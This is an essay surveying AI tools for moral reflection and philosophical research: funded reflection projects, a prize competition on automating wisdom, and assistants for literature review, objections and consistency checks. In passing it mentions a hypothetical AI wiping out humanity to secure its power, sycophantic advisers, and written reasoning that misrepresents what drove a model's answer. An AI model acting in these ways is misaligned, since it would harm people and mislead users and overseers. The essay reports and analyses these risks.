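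One of the stranger ideas is Consider, a tool from the Design Bioethics Laboratory at Oxford for moral disagreements so heated that people avoid the topic even with those who might agree with them. Cosmos Institute's *Radical ethical disagreement, latent reasoning, replication crises, and more* describes a session. The user picks a topic from a list and states her opinion. The model asks clarifying questions and works out a summary with her, which should stop it from attacking a caricature of her view. She then chooses how disagreeable the model should be and argues with it for ten minutes while it takes the other side. At the end she gets feedback on her moral beliefs and on where she and the model agreed.

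Consider is a directive assistant that argues against the user's view. On assisted dying, for example, an opponent would hear the case for it and a supporter the case against. This keeps the builders from pushing everyone the same way, but the tool challenges well-founded views as hard as prejudices. The Oxford team discussed the tool with 16 experts from philosophy, computer science, political science and psychology. The experts debated whether encountering disagreement leads people to revise their beliefs, and how to stop the tool from displacing conversations between people. They also found themselves trying to beat the tool instead of using it to reflect. Academics may be more prone to this than most people, but anyone who turns up the tool's disagreeability probably wants an argument.

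Priori, another Cosmos project, deals with the choices about tone, emphasis and values that shape every AI answer and that readers rarely see. Cosmos Institute says Priori shows these choices beside the answer as controls that the user can adjust. If an answer to Ruth assumed that her father's safety counts for more than his independence, she could see that assumption and change it. This would help with briefings whose order and emphasis steer the reader, but only if the choices shown are the ones that really shaped the answer, which users can't easily check.

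### The 2026 cohort

In 2026 Cosmos Institute announced its largest cohort of 80 projects. Forty are in a separate track on human autonomy, for projects that "help people practice judgment and self-formation". Another 33 are truth-seeking projects with FIRE, and seven came out of a philosophy seminar at Oxford.

Several of the autonomy projects require the user's own view before the AI gives one. Benchcraft is a lab notebook that requires the scientist's judgment before it offers an AI interpretation, and Preference-First Medical AI draws out a patient's values before recommending a treatment. Shared Commonplace sends the user's question to their friends and notes instead of answering it. PAUSE is a reflective chatbot that resists giving final verdicts on difficult questions. Viva examines people aloud, asking them to defend their ideas against expert-written standards. /remensio is a private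 journal that combines a log of someone's AI use with nightly reflection on how well they are living. On the truth-seeking track, Natalie Hogg is training a model on self-questioning, deliberately inconclusive prose and has named the project after Montaigne, the sixteenth-century French essayist.

All of these tools compete with ordinary chatbots that will give a verdict at once. Someone who asks PAUSE whether to leave her husband and gets no verdict can ask ChatGPT instead. The people most willing to use a tool that withholds answers may have the least need for it.

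Reflection tools are a minority of the cohort, even on the autonomy track. Many of the other projects measure, for example, whether people direct AI or defer to it, or whether legislators who use AI keep their independent judgment. Measurement seems a sensible use of small grants while so little is known about how the tools affect people.

Tan's scaffold would fit the autonomy track as it stands, and the first Cosmos cohort included a project called Socratic Mirror. The funders' reasons support different judgments of concluding tools, like the one that told Ruth to arrange a six-week trial stay. If a tool gave ministers sound verdicts on AI policy and the ministers simply followed them, that might well prevent the catastrophic errors of judgment that worry the Future of Life Foundation. But the ministers' deference would itself be a harm by the reasoning behind the Cosmos grants, however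 good the verdicts were. The funders differ in degree, since the foundation also hopes that tools will help people "make decisions they stand behind".

### What became of the prototypes

The Cosmos projects with the most visible results are only loosely related to reflection on values. Thought Refractor turns pasted text into flowcharts, concept maps, timelines and other diagrams to show an argument's structure from several angles. Its builder, Cheng-Wei Hu, who had left Google's NotebookLM, founded Wondering, a company that uses the method. Cosmos Institute reports that Wondering's learning app recently reached number two on Product Hunt, a site that ranks new products by users' votes. Paul de Font-Reaulx worked on DeliberationBench, which evaluates AI persuasion by comparing it with discussion among a diverse group of people, and has since co-founded Sophron Research, a non-profit that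 evaluates AI.

Other projects led to papers. A paper on a language model that learns to predict the year a text was written was accepted at ACL 2026, a leading conference on language technology. Giovanni Occhipinti's method for detecting when a model's written reasoning misrepresents what drove its answer was accepted at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. MoSaIC, which maps the questions, challenges and shared discoveries in a group of learners, led to two conference papers and part of a doctorate at MIT. These are respectable results for grants of this size, but the work is more about models and classrooms than about people's values.

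At least one builder seems to have moved on from his project. Campus was a learning tool that adapted complex projects to the user's skill and asked her for information, the reverse of a typical chatbot conversation. Its builder renamed it Whole Earth AI, wrote up what he had learned and then started a different company. There are probably many more such cases, since Cosmos Institute chose which past projects to highlight and funders seldom publicise the ones that fail.

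The reflection tools are still being developed. Priori is taking sign-ups, and its developer has accepted a Cosmos fellowship to continue the research. The Consider team is using the seminar's criticisms in its next version. Tan had a working prototype and was looking for institutions to test it, people to build it with him and funders to subsidise access. Government strategy groups, utilities and consultancies were also trying it, and one tester offered to buy a custom version for middle managers. Commercial demand may therefore shift the tool towards office strategy and away from the students Tan designed it for.

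A reply in the comments on Forethought's newsletter, apparently from someone at the Future of Life Foundation, said that work continues on several of the 2025 fellowship projects, in several cases with the foundation's support. It was uncertain whether there would be more fellowships. The foundation's 2026 competition, *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs*, offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for ways of using AI to build reliable knowledge bases, which would mainly help informing tools. By 1 October the foundation had announced more than $200,000 in awards.

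### Other funders

These sums are tiny next to a large AI company's budget, and small even by the standards of AI philanthropy. Shapira (2026), who helps recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, puts its 2026 round at $20 million to $40 million in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*. The money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic, which makes Claude. Tallinn's priority is preventing human extinction from AI, but the fund also covers "collective intelligence enhancement" and has a separate track for uses of AI that strengthen freedom. The developer of a reflection tool could therefore apply with either the Future of Life Foundation's argument or the Cosmos Institute's. Tallinn has also sat on the Future of Life Institute's board since it began, so the two sources of money are less independent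 than they look.

Smaller sums are available for philosophy itself. Cosmos and the Institute for Humane Studies give scholars in the humanities and social sciences AI tools and credits, typically worth less than $5,000. The *AI Philosophy Competition* offers $11,000 in prizes for essays written mostly by AI. Philosophers will judge the entries, which are due by 31 October 2026.

### Evidence about users

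Startups and prizes aren't evidence that anyone's judgment improved. The evidence offered for Confidence Interval was its testers' opinions, and for Consider it was the reactions of 16 experts. Priori seems closest to being properly tested. Its developer is studying the tool's effects on autonomy with Cathy Fang, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab. Cosmos Institute credits Fang with leading the first randomised trial of how chatbots affect their users' psychological and social lives. She also won a Cosmos grant, for an AI that challenges users' assumptions in an imitation of their own voice.

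The grants' short timetable makes such studies difficult. Researchers would have to observe how people make decisions some time after they stop using a tool, and 90 days is barely enough to build one. The 2026 cohort does include (Human)RationalityBench, which is meant to measure whether AI strengthens or degrades the way people form beliefs. Cosmos planned to open applications for that cohort's main tracks in late June 2026, so its builders have probably had little time to produce results.

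## A competition on automating wisdom and philosophy

In April 2024, the year before those two programmes began, Cotton-Barratt announced an essay competition with AI Impacts, a research group that studies how advanced AI might affect the world. The competition covered more basic questions: whether machines could do wise or philosophical thinking at all, and what it would take to build ones that did. The prizes came to $25,000, less than the programmes' funding.

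Cotton-Barratt feared that AI would get good at carrying out clever plans before it got good at avoiding foolish ones. A plan can defeat its own purpose even if every step is sensible and follows well from the last. Humans could make some of these errors, such as deciding what rights AI systems should have based on a mistaken theory of consciousness. AI systems could make others. In his most extreme case, an AI wipes out humanity to secure its power and later, on reflection, regrets it. He didn't claim to know which danger was worst. In his FAQ, he answered "Maybe!" to the question of whether this was all just work on making AI more capable, but added that a system's wisdom might or might not keep up with its general cleverness.

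The competition drew 90 entries, only one of which was obviously written by a language model, according to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. The judges were Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit; Linh Chi Nguyen, who studies how AI systems make decisions; and the philosophers Bradford Saad and David Manley. They agreed more on which four essays were best than on how to rank them, so they split $20,000 among those four and gave ten others $500 each. AI Impacts (2024) published winning essays on its site that October.

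### Wisdom as stored experience

Rudolf Laine won the largest prize, $7,000, for an argument about where wisdom comes from. He contrasts two ways of solving a problem. Direct optimisation means searching through the options on the spot, as a chess program does when it looks ahead. Amortised optimisation means applying what earlier searching and experience have established, as a doctor does when recognising a rash at a glance. Laine thinks a lot of wisdom is amortised. One of his examples is the laborious traditional way of making cassava, a South American root, safe to eat. The method protects people even though they can't explain it. Someone who took a shortcut would save a lot of time but be slowly poisoned and fall ill perhaps twenty years later, too late for anyone to see the connection.

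Laine also asks whether stored experience will still matter once AI speeds up change. His model adds up all past problem-solving, discounts whatever has gone out of date, and compares the result with the problem-solving going on now. Suppose that problem-solving grows by 2 percent a year and old results lose 3 percent of their relevance a year. Stored experience then settles at about 20 years' worth of current effort (1 divided by 0.05). If AI raises growth to 30 percent, it settles at about three years' worth. Laine concludes that stored experience never becomes worthless, but on these figures it loses most of its advantage. It would presumably lose more, because faster change would also make old results go out of date sooner.

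Manley objected that following inherited practices is only sometimes wise, and that their being inherited doesn't show when. Some practices survive because they spread easily, whether or not they help anyone. A wise person asks where a practice came from and whether conditions have changed, which takes the explicit reasoning that Laine separates from wisdom. Manley advised Laine's readers to also read the runner-up Oscar Delaney, who argued against making AI "wise" at all. Delaney sees wisdom as intuition that other people have to take on faith, and he wants early powerful AI to give reasons that a human can check.

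Suppose a tool trained on thousands of family histories recommended that Ruth move her father before he fell a third time, and its only explanation was that this fitted the pattern. The pattern might reflect a great deal of hard experience, or it might exist because families who are glad they moved a parent write about it more often than families who regret it. Ruth couldn't tell which, so Manley seems right about advisers even if Laine is right about cassava. Saad was more enthusiastic and thought Laine's distinction explained much of the difference between intelligence and wisdom. Nguyen trusted Laine because he kept raising the objections she was about to make, but she found no big original idea in the essay.

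### Turning philosophy into a method

Thane Ruthenis won $6,000 for *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, an attempt to define philosophy precisely enough that people could scale it up or automate it. Ruthenis describes philosophical reasoning as the search for new ontologies. An ontology here is a small set of concepts that divides a subject into parts people can study separately, as atoms and molecules do for chemistry. A bad ontology works only for the examples that inspired it. For example, chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston, but to fit their experiments they had to assume it had positive weight in some materials and negative weight in metals.

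Ruthenis borrows a formal version of the idea from the AI researcher John Wentworth. Take a set of detailed facts, L₁, L₂ and so on, and a summary of them, H. The summary is a good one if, for anyone who knows it, the other facts add almost nothing about any single fact:

P(Lᵢ | H and all the other facts) ≈ P(Lᵢ | H)

The facts might, for example, describe small pieces of a spinning gear. You can learn a lot about the other pieces by examining one, but very little once you know the gear's speed and material, which summarize them all. Ruthenis counts using a summary you already have as ordinary thinking, however difficult, and finding a new one as philosophical thinking. This neatly explains why physics and psychology separated from philosophy, since specialists could take over once someone had found workable concepts.

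Manley thought Ruthenis had described one thing philosophers do, which other theorists do too. Physicists who argue about whether the world is made of strings are also looking for an ontology. Philosophers of physics work on the questions that observation may be unable to settle even in principle. This difference matters for automation because a program could excel at summarising data and still make no progress on questions that no data will answer. Saad and Nguyen both wanted people to read the essay critically. Saad thought it theorised about philosophy without much familiarity with the discipline, and Nguyen found that it stated many claims without arguing for them.

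The definition works less well for ethics. Ruthenis starts from moral feelings and looks for the principles behind them. Someone who feels bad about stealing, for example, can imagine stealing with no chance of getting caught. If it still feels bad, fear of punishment can't be the whole reason. This is a good exercise, and a questioning tool could easily lead someone through it. But Ruthenis accepts that people sometimes discard a feeling before they look for the principle, and treats this as a choice about which data to summarise. Much moral disagreement is about that choice. Ruth can't use the definition until she has decided whether her horror at the night on the kitchen floor should count against her father's wish to stay.

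Ruthenis's account of wisdom is more convincing than Laine's. It defines wisdom as predicting how your own way of deciding will turn out. At one in the morning, reading for another fifteen minutes looks harmless, and it looks just as harmless at 1:15. A wise reader remembers the night when deciding this way kept them up until 6:40, and goes to bed. Manley preferred Ruthenis's account because it explains why some stored habits aren't wise, and why a person can sometimes work out a wise rule without years of experience.

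### Training a wise adviser

Chris Leong won $4,000 for more practical work. *An Overview of "Obvious" Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors* compares four ways to build an adviser. Developers could train a model to imitate particular people they consider wise. They could train it on demonstrations and ratings of wise answers, much as companies already train chatbots. They could work out the principles of wisdom and build an adviser that follows them. Or they could have a model pick relevant sayings and anecdotes from a fixed collection and leave the user to apply them.

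Leong thinks the collection would be too weak and the principles would take longer than we have. Ratings are the most familiar method, but Leong expects them to go wrong because wisdom is disputed and its results can take years to appear. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user, would be especially bad here, since the wording of a question about how to live usually reveals what the person hopes to hear. A rater may also approve an answer because he reads it sensibly, while a later user may read the same words in a way that leads to disaster.

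Leong favours imitation because its results are easier to check. Developers can't easily find out whether a piece of advice is wise, but they can ask a living person whether she would have given it. For a dead thinker, they can hold back some of the writings and test the model's predictions against them. Leong also expects users to be less trusting when several imitated advisers openly disagree.

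This makes the training easier to check, but a perfect imitation of someone who is wrong about digital minds will be wrong about them too. Developers still have to choose whom to imitate. Leong rightly replies that every method involves such a choice and that imitation at least makes it visible, which is useful. The case for imitation didn't convince Nguyen, who valued the comparison of methods more.

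Gabriel Recchia won $3,000 for *Should we just be building more datasets?* (2024), which proposes building better training data, with examples that teach skills such as spotting an error in an argument, breaking up a task, or noticing that small mistakes are adding up. Saad wanted to see more work of this straightforward kind, partly because philosophers can already help with it. Nguyen liked the proposal but noted that it did not address the main question of whether AI can learn wisdom from more data.

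Recchia's later paper with Mangat and colleagues, *FindTheFlaws* (2026), presents five sets of long answers in which experts have either confirmed the reasoning or marked its errors. The subjects are medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language with strictly logical grammar. Leading models varied in how well they found the flaws. None of the sets covers philosophy or ethics, where two experts might mark different steps as the error. The work will help a great deal if skill at finding flaws carries over from medicine to arguments about promises, but that would need a separate test.

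### The wisdom explosion

Some researchers expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and each version makes the next improvement easier. In *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, Leong asks whether people should aim for a similar process with wisdom. The improving system would include people as well as AI, perhaps spread over several cooperating organisations. They would use an adviser to decide how to build a better one, then use the better one to decide how to build its successor. Leong thinks wisdom could build on itself in this way because wiser people are better at telling good advice from bad and at noticing which assumptions to question.

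Leong also thinks this would be safer than racing for intelligence. Reckless people are less likely to want a wise adviser, and less able to build one if they start with poor judgment. If they got one anyway, it might make them less reckless. And since the wisest people aren't always the most intelligent, fairly weak models might be enough. Leong concedes in a footnote that OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that reasoned at length before answering, made it less likely that weak models would be enough.

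Such a loop can make advice worse as well as better. For example, an adviser might consider 100 changes to its successor, of which 50 would improve the advice and 50 would make it worse while sounding better. If it judges 60 percent of them correctly, it adopts 30 improvements and 20 mistakes, and the successor will probably judge better still. If it judges only 45 percent correctly, it adopts about 22 improvements and 28 mistakes, and the next round starts from a worse position. Leong accepts that the process won't start below some minimum level of wisdom, but suspects that this level is low and mostly requires not being trapped in an ideology. Leong may be right, but people trapped in an ideology seldom think they are, and a decline would be hard to notice because the advice would sound wiser every year.

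An intelligence explosion has less of this problem because developers have more ground truth to test each version against. Leong acknowledges that this makes intelligence easier to train, but argues that careful developers can still train wisdom using problems with known solutions. The idea isn't yet a plan anyone should rely on, but it is worth exploring on a small scale, with people outside the loop checking whether decisions turn out better.

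### Machines that question their aims

In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, one of the runner-up essays, Jacob Sparks argues that a widely useful AI can be good only if it makes its own moral judgments, which requires the ability to step back from any aim and ask whether pursuing it would be right. None of the training methods described above clearly provides this ability. Sparks thinks a machine built to maximise a score can't step back in this way, because it has no distance from that goal. A machine that copies people's moral verdicts can't either, and it might also freeze the moral opinions of one time and place.

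Sparks's main opponent is the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wants machines to learn people's preferences by watching them and to stay uncertain about what those preferences are. Sparks objects that people can prefer terrible things, as when majorities have preferred to keep others in subservient roles because of their race or sex. Russell would give a cruel preference less weight because satisfying it frustrates other people's preferences, but Sparks thinks it should have no weight, even if everyone shares it.

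This is a good objection to treating preferences as the final standard, but the positive proposal is much weaker. Sparks suggests that a machine might gain some moral distance by staying permanently uncertain about its goal, and Nguyen strongly disagreed with that part of the essay. A machine can be unsure which of two scores to maximise without questioning whether it should maximise either. Sparks sees this difficulty and asks whether moral uncertainty is deeper, but doesn't say how to build it.

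Most reflection tools don't need this ability. After reading the entries, Manley pointed out that people could automate philosophy either to improve human thinking or to have AI reach philosophical conclusions for us, and that a tool for the first purpose needn't be wise or philosophical itself. A questioning tool can ask Ruth whether her aims are good even if it can't question its own. Manley became more optimistic that AI could reach philosophical conclusions for us, but more hesitant about whether we should want it to.

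### Wei Dai's argument from philosophical difficulty

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, was due to be the fifth judge but withdrew because of timing. He thinks humanity may solve its technical problems faster than its philosophical ones, and that AI could widen the gap. This argument is one of the main reasons people want to automate philosophy, but it is also a main reason to distrust the result.

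Developers can test code by running it, but to train an AI to do philosophy they would have to specify what good philosophical method is, and nobody knows how. So AI may speed up engineering much more than philosophy. A company might then be able to create millions of digital minds before anyone has worked out whether deleting one is a crime.

The gap would remain even if AI were obedient. Ruthenis imagines people who switch on a powerful AI and, in their excitement, tell it to solve world hunger. It could carry out the plan they are picturing, or the one they would choose after an hour's thought, or it could tell them they are too confused to give such an order yet. Each of these is a way of doing what they meant, and choosing between them is a philosophical problem. Designers would have to recognize this problem before they built the system, and that requires some of the philosophical skill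 they might be hoping to get from it.

The case for automating philosophy is that only AI philosophers could keep up if AI transforms everything else while human philosophers continue at their usual pace. But if nobody can specify good philosophical method, it is hard to tell a good AI philosopher from one that has only learned to sound like one, and this could lead to epistemic misalignment.

Philosophers have taught students for more than two thousand years without an agreed account of their method, so progress must be possible without one. People recognise a devastating objection when they hear it. But human philosophers work slowly enough for rivals and later generations to catch their mistakes, and nobody would have time to check a program that produced a thousand papers a day. Having a model imitate good philosophers would help only up to a point, because it would also pick up their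 weaknesses, such as the sensitivity to the order of cases that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found. Wei Dai's argument seems to be a strong reason not to act on an AI's philosophical conclusions unexamined, but a much weaker reason to stop AI from looking for objections that people can then assess.

### Automating a whole inquiry

An AI doing a piece of philosophy from beginning to end, without a human philosopher to guide it, would first pose a question, such as whether a company that runs a thousand identical copies of a conscious program owes them a thousand times as much as it would owe one. It would then generate possible positions, look for objections, revise the positions and judge which one is best.

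An AI asking what each identical copy of a mind is owed could check whether philosophers had already discussed the question, but it would have no test of whether the question was a good one. Perhaps the question is a mistake because identical copies don't count as separate minds. Next, the AI might propose that every copy counts, that identical experiences count only once, or that copies begin to count separately when their experiences diverge. It could find positions it had missed by comparing this list with published work, but that wouldn't reveal a position nobody has thought of.

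Finding objections is the easiest step to check. If the AI states an argument formally, ordinary software can confirm whether the conclusion follows from the premises, but not whether the premises are true or whether an objection is serious or merely clever. Revision is easier to fake, because adding an exception to a view can answer nearly any objection. Some chemists defended the phlogiston theory for a while by proposing that phlogiston had negative weight. Rewarding an AI for answering objections would encourage it to produce theories of that kind.

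The last step, judging, has no independent check. People could rate the results, but *automated alignment is harder than you think*, an essay about using AI for safety research, warns that human approval doesn't indicate correctness on tasks this hard to supervise. It considers two alternatives. Developers can train AI on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over, though they can't test this directly, or they can split a hard task into pieces that people can supervise. Ruthenis's essay suggests why splitting tasks would be difficult in philosophy, where nobody knows how to divide the work.

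Cotton-Barratt's announcement suggested a "science of philosophy" that would test models on questions new to them while holding back the answers. For example, researchers could train a model only on text written before 1963, the year Edmund Gettier published his famous counterexamples to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, and see whether the model found such counterexamples itself. The experiment would be a good one, but philosophers agree about few results as firmly as they agree about Gettier's, and if Ruthenis is right, the questions with the clearest answers have mostly moved from philosophy to the sciences. A model that did well on questions with known answers could still do badly on open ones, such as those about digital minds.

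None of the prize essays reported such an experiment. Stuhlmüller wanted work that improves the concepts, is soundly reasoned and stays in contact with experiments or working systems, and thought the essays met one or one and a half of these criteria on average. Saad became more convinced that grand theories of how to automate philosophy are extremely hard to produce, and more hopeful about narrower projects, including tests of how well existing models reason about philosophy. A runner-up essay by Rio Popper and Clem von Stengel proposed tests of a model's ability to draw conclusions from premises that appeared in different contexts. Nguyen enjoyed the essay, but guessed that the benefit to philosophy would not justify how much training this ability would advance dangerous uses of AI.

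The AI Philosophy Competition, whose essays are written mostly by AI, is a more direct experiment, but its judges have not yet chosen winners. Prizes will show that some of the essays impressed experts, which would be some evidence against one commenter's complaint this year that AI was barely improving at philosophy. A harder test would be to publish the winning essays without saying who or what wrote them, and see how many still have defenders after other philosophers have spent a few years trying to refute them.

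## Research assistants for philosophers

Philosophers already use AI for parts of an inquiry. An assistant can find relevant literature, raise objections to a draft, or check whether an author's claims are consistent, while the philosopher decides what to believe. Suppose Helen, an ethicist, is writing a paper about whether it is wrong to boil crabs alive. She thinks it probably isn't, but she doesn't know the literature on animal minds and wants to hear the main objections before a referee raises them.

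### Reviewing the literature

A philosopher could use PhilLit to review the literature on a question. Himmelreich and Meyer introduced the tool in early 2026 in *Can AI Write a Useful Philosophical Literature Review?* It runs on Claude and produces an overview of 3,000 to 4,000 words with an annotated bibliography, for about $9 to $13 in Anthropic fees. Himmelreich and Meyer compare the result to an encyclopedia article written to answer one reader's question.

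A system like this first splits Helen's topic into parts, such as the evidence for pain in crustaceans and the moral status of animals, and searches academic databases for each part. Then it screens out duplicates and irrelevant papers, such as fisheries research on keeping crabs fresh. It extracts the thesis and main argument from each remaining paper, sorts these into positions and replies, and writes a summary with citations. PhilLit also checks every author, title and page number against bibliographic records and deletes any detail it can't confirm.

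Extraction matters most to philosophers, who want to know who holds a view and why. In *Play a Game to Improve a Philosophical Research Tool*, Bourget (2024) hoped to enable PhilPapers, the online index of philosophical writing he co-founded, to answer questions such as "Who argues that P?" He made a game to help train the AI to do this.

The best-known failure is citing works that don't exist. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models, most of them small and cheap, for references in engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI without letting them search the web. Between 11 and 57 percent of each model's references had no convincing match in three scholarly databases. The true rates are probably a little lower, since 8 of 75 references classed as invented turned out to be real.

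Web search reduces the problem of invented references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links cited by ten systems from 2024 and 2025. Depending on the system, 3 to 13 percent of the links were dead and weren't in the main archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. In a separate test across 32 fields, theology had the highest share of dead links, at 11.4 percent, and business the lowest, at 5.4 percent. Letting models check their own links with a small program cut the share of dead links to under 1 percent by Rao and colleagues' count, although the program couldn't classify another 10 to 20 percent.

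Invented references are therefore largely fixable, and PhilLit's checks should catch most of them. But many authors evidently don't check their references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that about 147,000 nonexistent references entered four collections of research papers in 2025.

Real sources that don't support the claim are harder to catch than invented ones. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 real citations that three freely downloadable models gave in answers to biomedical questions. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37 percent of cases, supported part of it in 47 percent, and was the wrong paper in 16 percent. An AI model made these judgments, and a second one put the share of wrong papers at 11 percent. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found a similar weakness in longer research reports by 14 models. The links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but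 the claims attached to them were less reliable, and became less accurate when the models searched more deeply.

Neither study singles out philosophy, so these rates may not apply to it, but philosophical writing is easy to summarise wrongly. A philosopher may spend ten pages building the best case that crabs have only reflexes, then reject it on the eleventh. Checking the author, title and page number would not catch a summary that lists her as a defender of the reflex view.

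Helen also wants to know whether anyone has already made her point. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) gave six systems a set of papers and asked how closely the papers matched new research questions. The systems reported a near match 38 times, and independent checks rejected 26 of those reports. When the systems checked their own work, they withdrew 21 of the 26 wrong matches, but also 3 of the 12 correct ones. An assistant that makes this mistake could easily persuade Helen to drop an original idea, which is worse than sending her to read a paper she didn't need.

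A review can also narrow the debate even if it is accurate. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared models' answers to contested public questions with answers people had written. Models from different companies gave the same few main arguments. Asking them for variety recovered only part of the range in the human answers, and even when the researchers supplied a writer's main argument, the models' supporting reasons stayed narrow. A literature review should have less of this problem because it starts from real papers, but the model still determines how much space each position gets.

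Fame may also influence the choice. For every model in Naser's audit, the real references had a median of at least 359 citations. A commenter on Himmelreich and Meyer's post asked what they had done about bias in the tool. Himmelreich replied that they had built in nothing against it, but that asking colleagues and relying on citations is probably more biased. The commenter explained that they were mostly worried about prestige, and that PhilLit might make a few important papers look like the only ones worth reading. Himmelreich's comparison may well hold for any one philosopher. But colleagues have different biases, so together they keep more of the literature in view, while people who rely on the same tool will tend to overlook the same papers.

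Himmelreich and Meyer say they don't know how good the reviews are. When they released PhilLit, they were recruiting philosophers to test it on topics those philosophers already knew well. That is the right test, because Helen can't tell which positions are missing from a review of a field she has never studied.

### Generating objections

The simplest way for Helen to get objections is to give an AI her argument and ask for the strongest case against each premise. Other systems use a separate AI as the critic. In Claudistotle, an open-source program for philosophical research, a reviewer called Athena criticises the draft and a reviser called Calliope rewrites it, for three rounds. If both run on the same model, Athena may well miss the same problems as Calliope.

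A model can produce fifty objections to an argument in a few minutes, but it is hard to find the few that deserve an answer. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected 951 critiques of short arguments about ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory and other subjects. Models wrote 478 of them. The researchers and two colleagues rated each critique on several scales. The most important were centrality (how much the argument depends on the point being criticized), strength (how well the criticism of that point succeeds) and correctness. If a critic proved that a philosopher had misdated an experiment on crabs, but her argument didn't depend on the date, the objection would be strong but not central.

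One argument in the dataset is meant to derive an "ought" from an "is", which David Hume doubted anyone could do: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is plausible but mistaken, because the premise only reports what Dahlia believes, and anyone can accept it without thinking Bertie ought to do anything. A better critique is that the second premise endorses Dahlia's moral beliefs by calling all her beliefs true. Three human raters gave the first critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4, one of the best models of mid-2025, gave it 0.9 and called it excellent.

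Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a verdict without thinking much. The best model they tested, GPT-5, still did much better than chance. They gave it pairs of critiques of the same argument and penalised it whenever it preferred the one that the main human rater had scored lower, with a bigger penalty for a bigger gap between the scores. Its average penalty was 0.080, against 0.173 for random guessing. Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference, which they tentatively attribute to training that concentrates on mathematics and code. Models newer than those tested may do better, since the newer models in their ranking generally beat the older ones.

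Model-written critiques were disproportionately weak in this collection, but that is poor evidence about the objections Helen would get. Cooper and colleagues picked many of them because AI judges disagreed about them or rated them highly, sometimes wrongly. The time experts took to rate the critiques is more informative. They needed about 5 to 15 minutes for a short argument and critique, so Helen would need about two to five hours to consider twenty short objections properly. She will probably skim them and take the ones that sound best, in which case she would mistakenly accept the "ought" critique.

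The raters didn't score novelty, and other evidence about it is indirect. *Argument Rarity-based Originality Assessment for AI-Assisted Writing* (2026) compared 1,375 essays by people with 1,000 by AI, and found the AI essays' claims about one-fifth as original. A program measured originality by how rare a claim was, so a silly claim could count as original. The essays that scored highest for quality also tended to make the most common claims. A common objection may be what Helen needs, because a referee is likely to raise it. But if the assistant runs out of objections, that is weak evidence that her argument is safe.

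### Checking for consistency

A consistency checker splits a draft into separate claims and records how they are logically related, such as which claims imply or exclude others. It then searches for a way all the claims could be true together. If there is none, it can point to the claims that conflict.

*A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019) describes how a philosopher can analyze an argument with a proof assistant, which is software that checks formal proofs step by step. She translates the prose into formulas and tests whether the argument is valid, whether its premises are consistent and whether it is circular. The first translation will most likely fail, so she adjusts the formulas and the definitions behind them and tries again. Repeating this can reveal an assumption that the argument's author never stated, but it can also turn a bad argument into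 a good one that the author never made. A language model could draft the translations much faster, but with the same risk.

Most philosophers hold their views with some doubt, which a checker can represent with credences, degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. Suppose Helen reports these:

- Crabs feel pain (call this p): 0.8.
- It is wrong to cause an animal pain just for a better dinner (q): 0.8.
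- If p and q, then it is wrong to boil crabs alive (r): 0.9. She leaves some doubt because a crab might die too quickly to suffer.
- It is not wrong to boil crabs alive (not-r): 0.7.

Any three of these numbers could stand together, but all four can't. If p, q and the conditional are all true, r must be true as well. So r can be false only if at least one of them is false, and Helen's own credences put the chances of that at 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The chance that at least one is false can't be more than the sum, 0.5. Therefore:

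credence in r ≥ 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.5

Her credence in not-r can then be at most 0.5, so a credence of 0.7 is incoherent. Helen could easily write a whole paper without noticing, since each number looks reasonable on its own and she may defend p in one section and not-r in another.

The checker can't determine which belief she should revise. She could lower her confidence in not-r to 0.5 and admit that she doesn't know whether boiling crabs is wrong. She could keep it at 0.7 and lower her confidence that crabs feel pain to 0.6, or her confidence in the conditional to 0.7. She could also adjust all four slightly. Each option restores coherence, and choosing between them requires evidence about crabs and a moral judgement about boiling them for food.

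Even the size of the conflict depends on how "if p and q, then r" is translated. The calculation above treats it as false only when p and q are true and r is false. Helen may instead have meant that her credence in r would be 0.9 if she learned that p and q were true. Since she must give p and q together at least 0.6, her credence in r would then have to be at least 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. A credence of 0.48 in not-r, which leaves 0.52 for r, would be consistent with the first reading but not the second. A tool should therefore show her its translation and ask whether that is what she meant.

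### A formula for reflective equilibrium

Helen could settle the conflict by working towards reflective equilibrium, revising her principles and her judgments until they fit. The formal model by Beisbart and colleagues states what she would be aiming for. It represents her position as a set of judgments and a theory meant to systematise them, and scores the two together:

score = (a × account) + (s × systematicity) + (f × faithfulness)

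Account measures how well the theory fits the judgments she now holds. Systematicity is higher when a few principles cover a lot. Faithfulness measures how far she has kept the judgments she started with. The weights a, s and f determine how much each one counts.

The model keeps Helen's judgments fixed and looks for the theory with the best score, then keeps that theory fixed and looks for the best-scoring set of judgments, and repeats. According to *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, a summary by Betz's research group, DebateLab@KIT, this always reaches a point where neither step changes anything. There may still be a better position that she could reach only by changing both the theory and the judgments at once.

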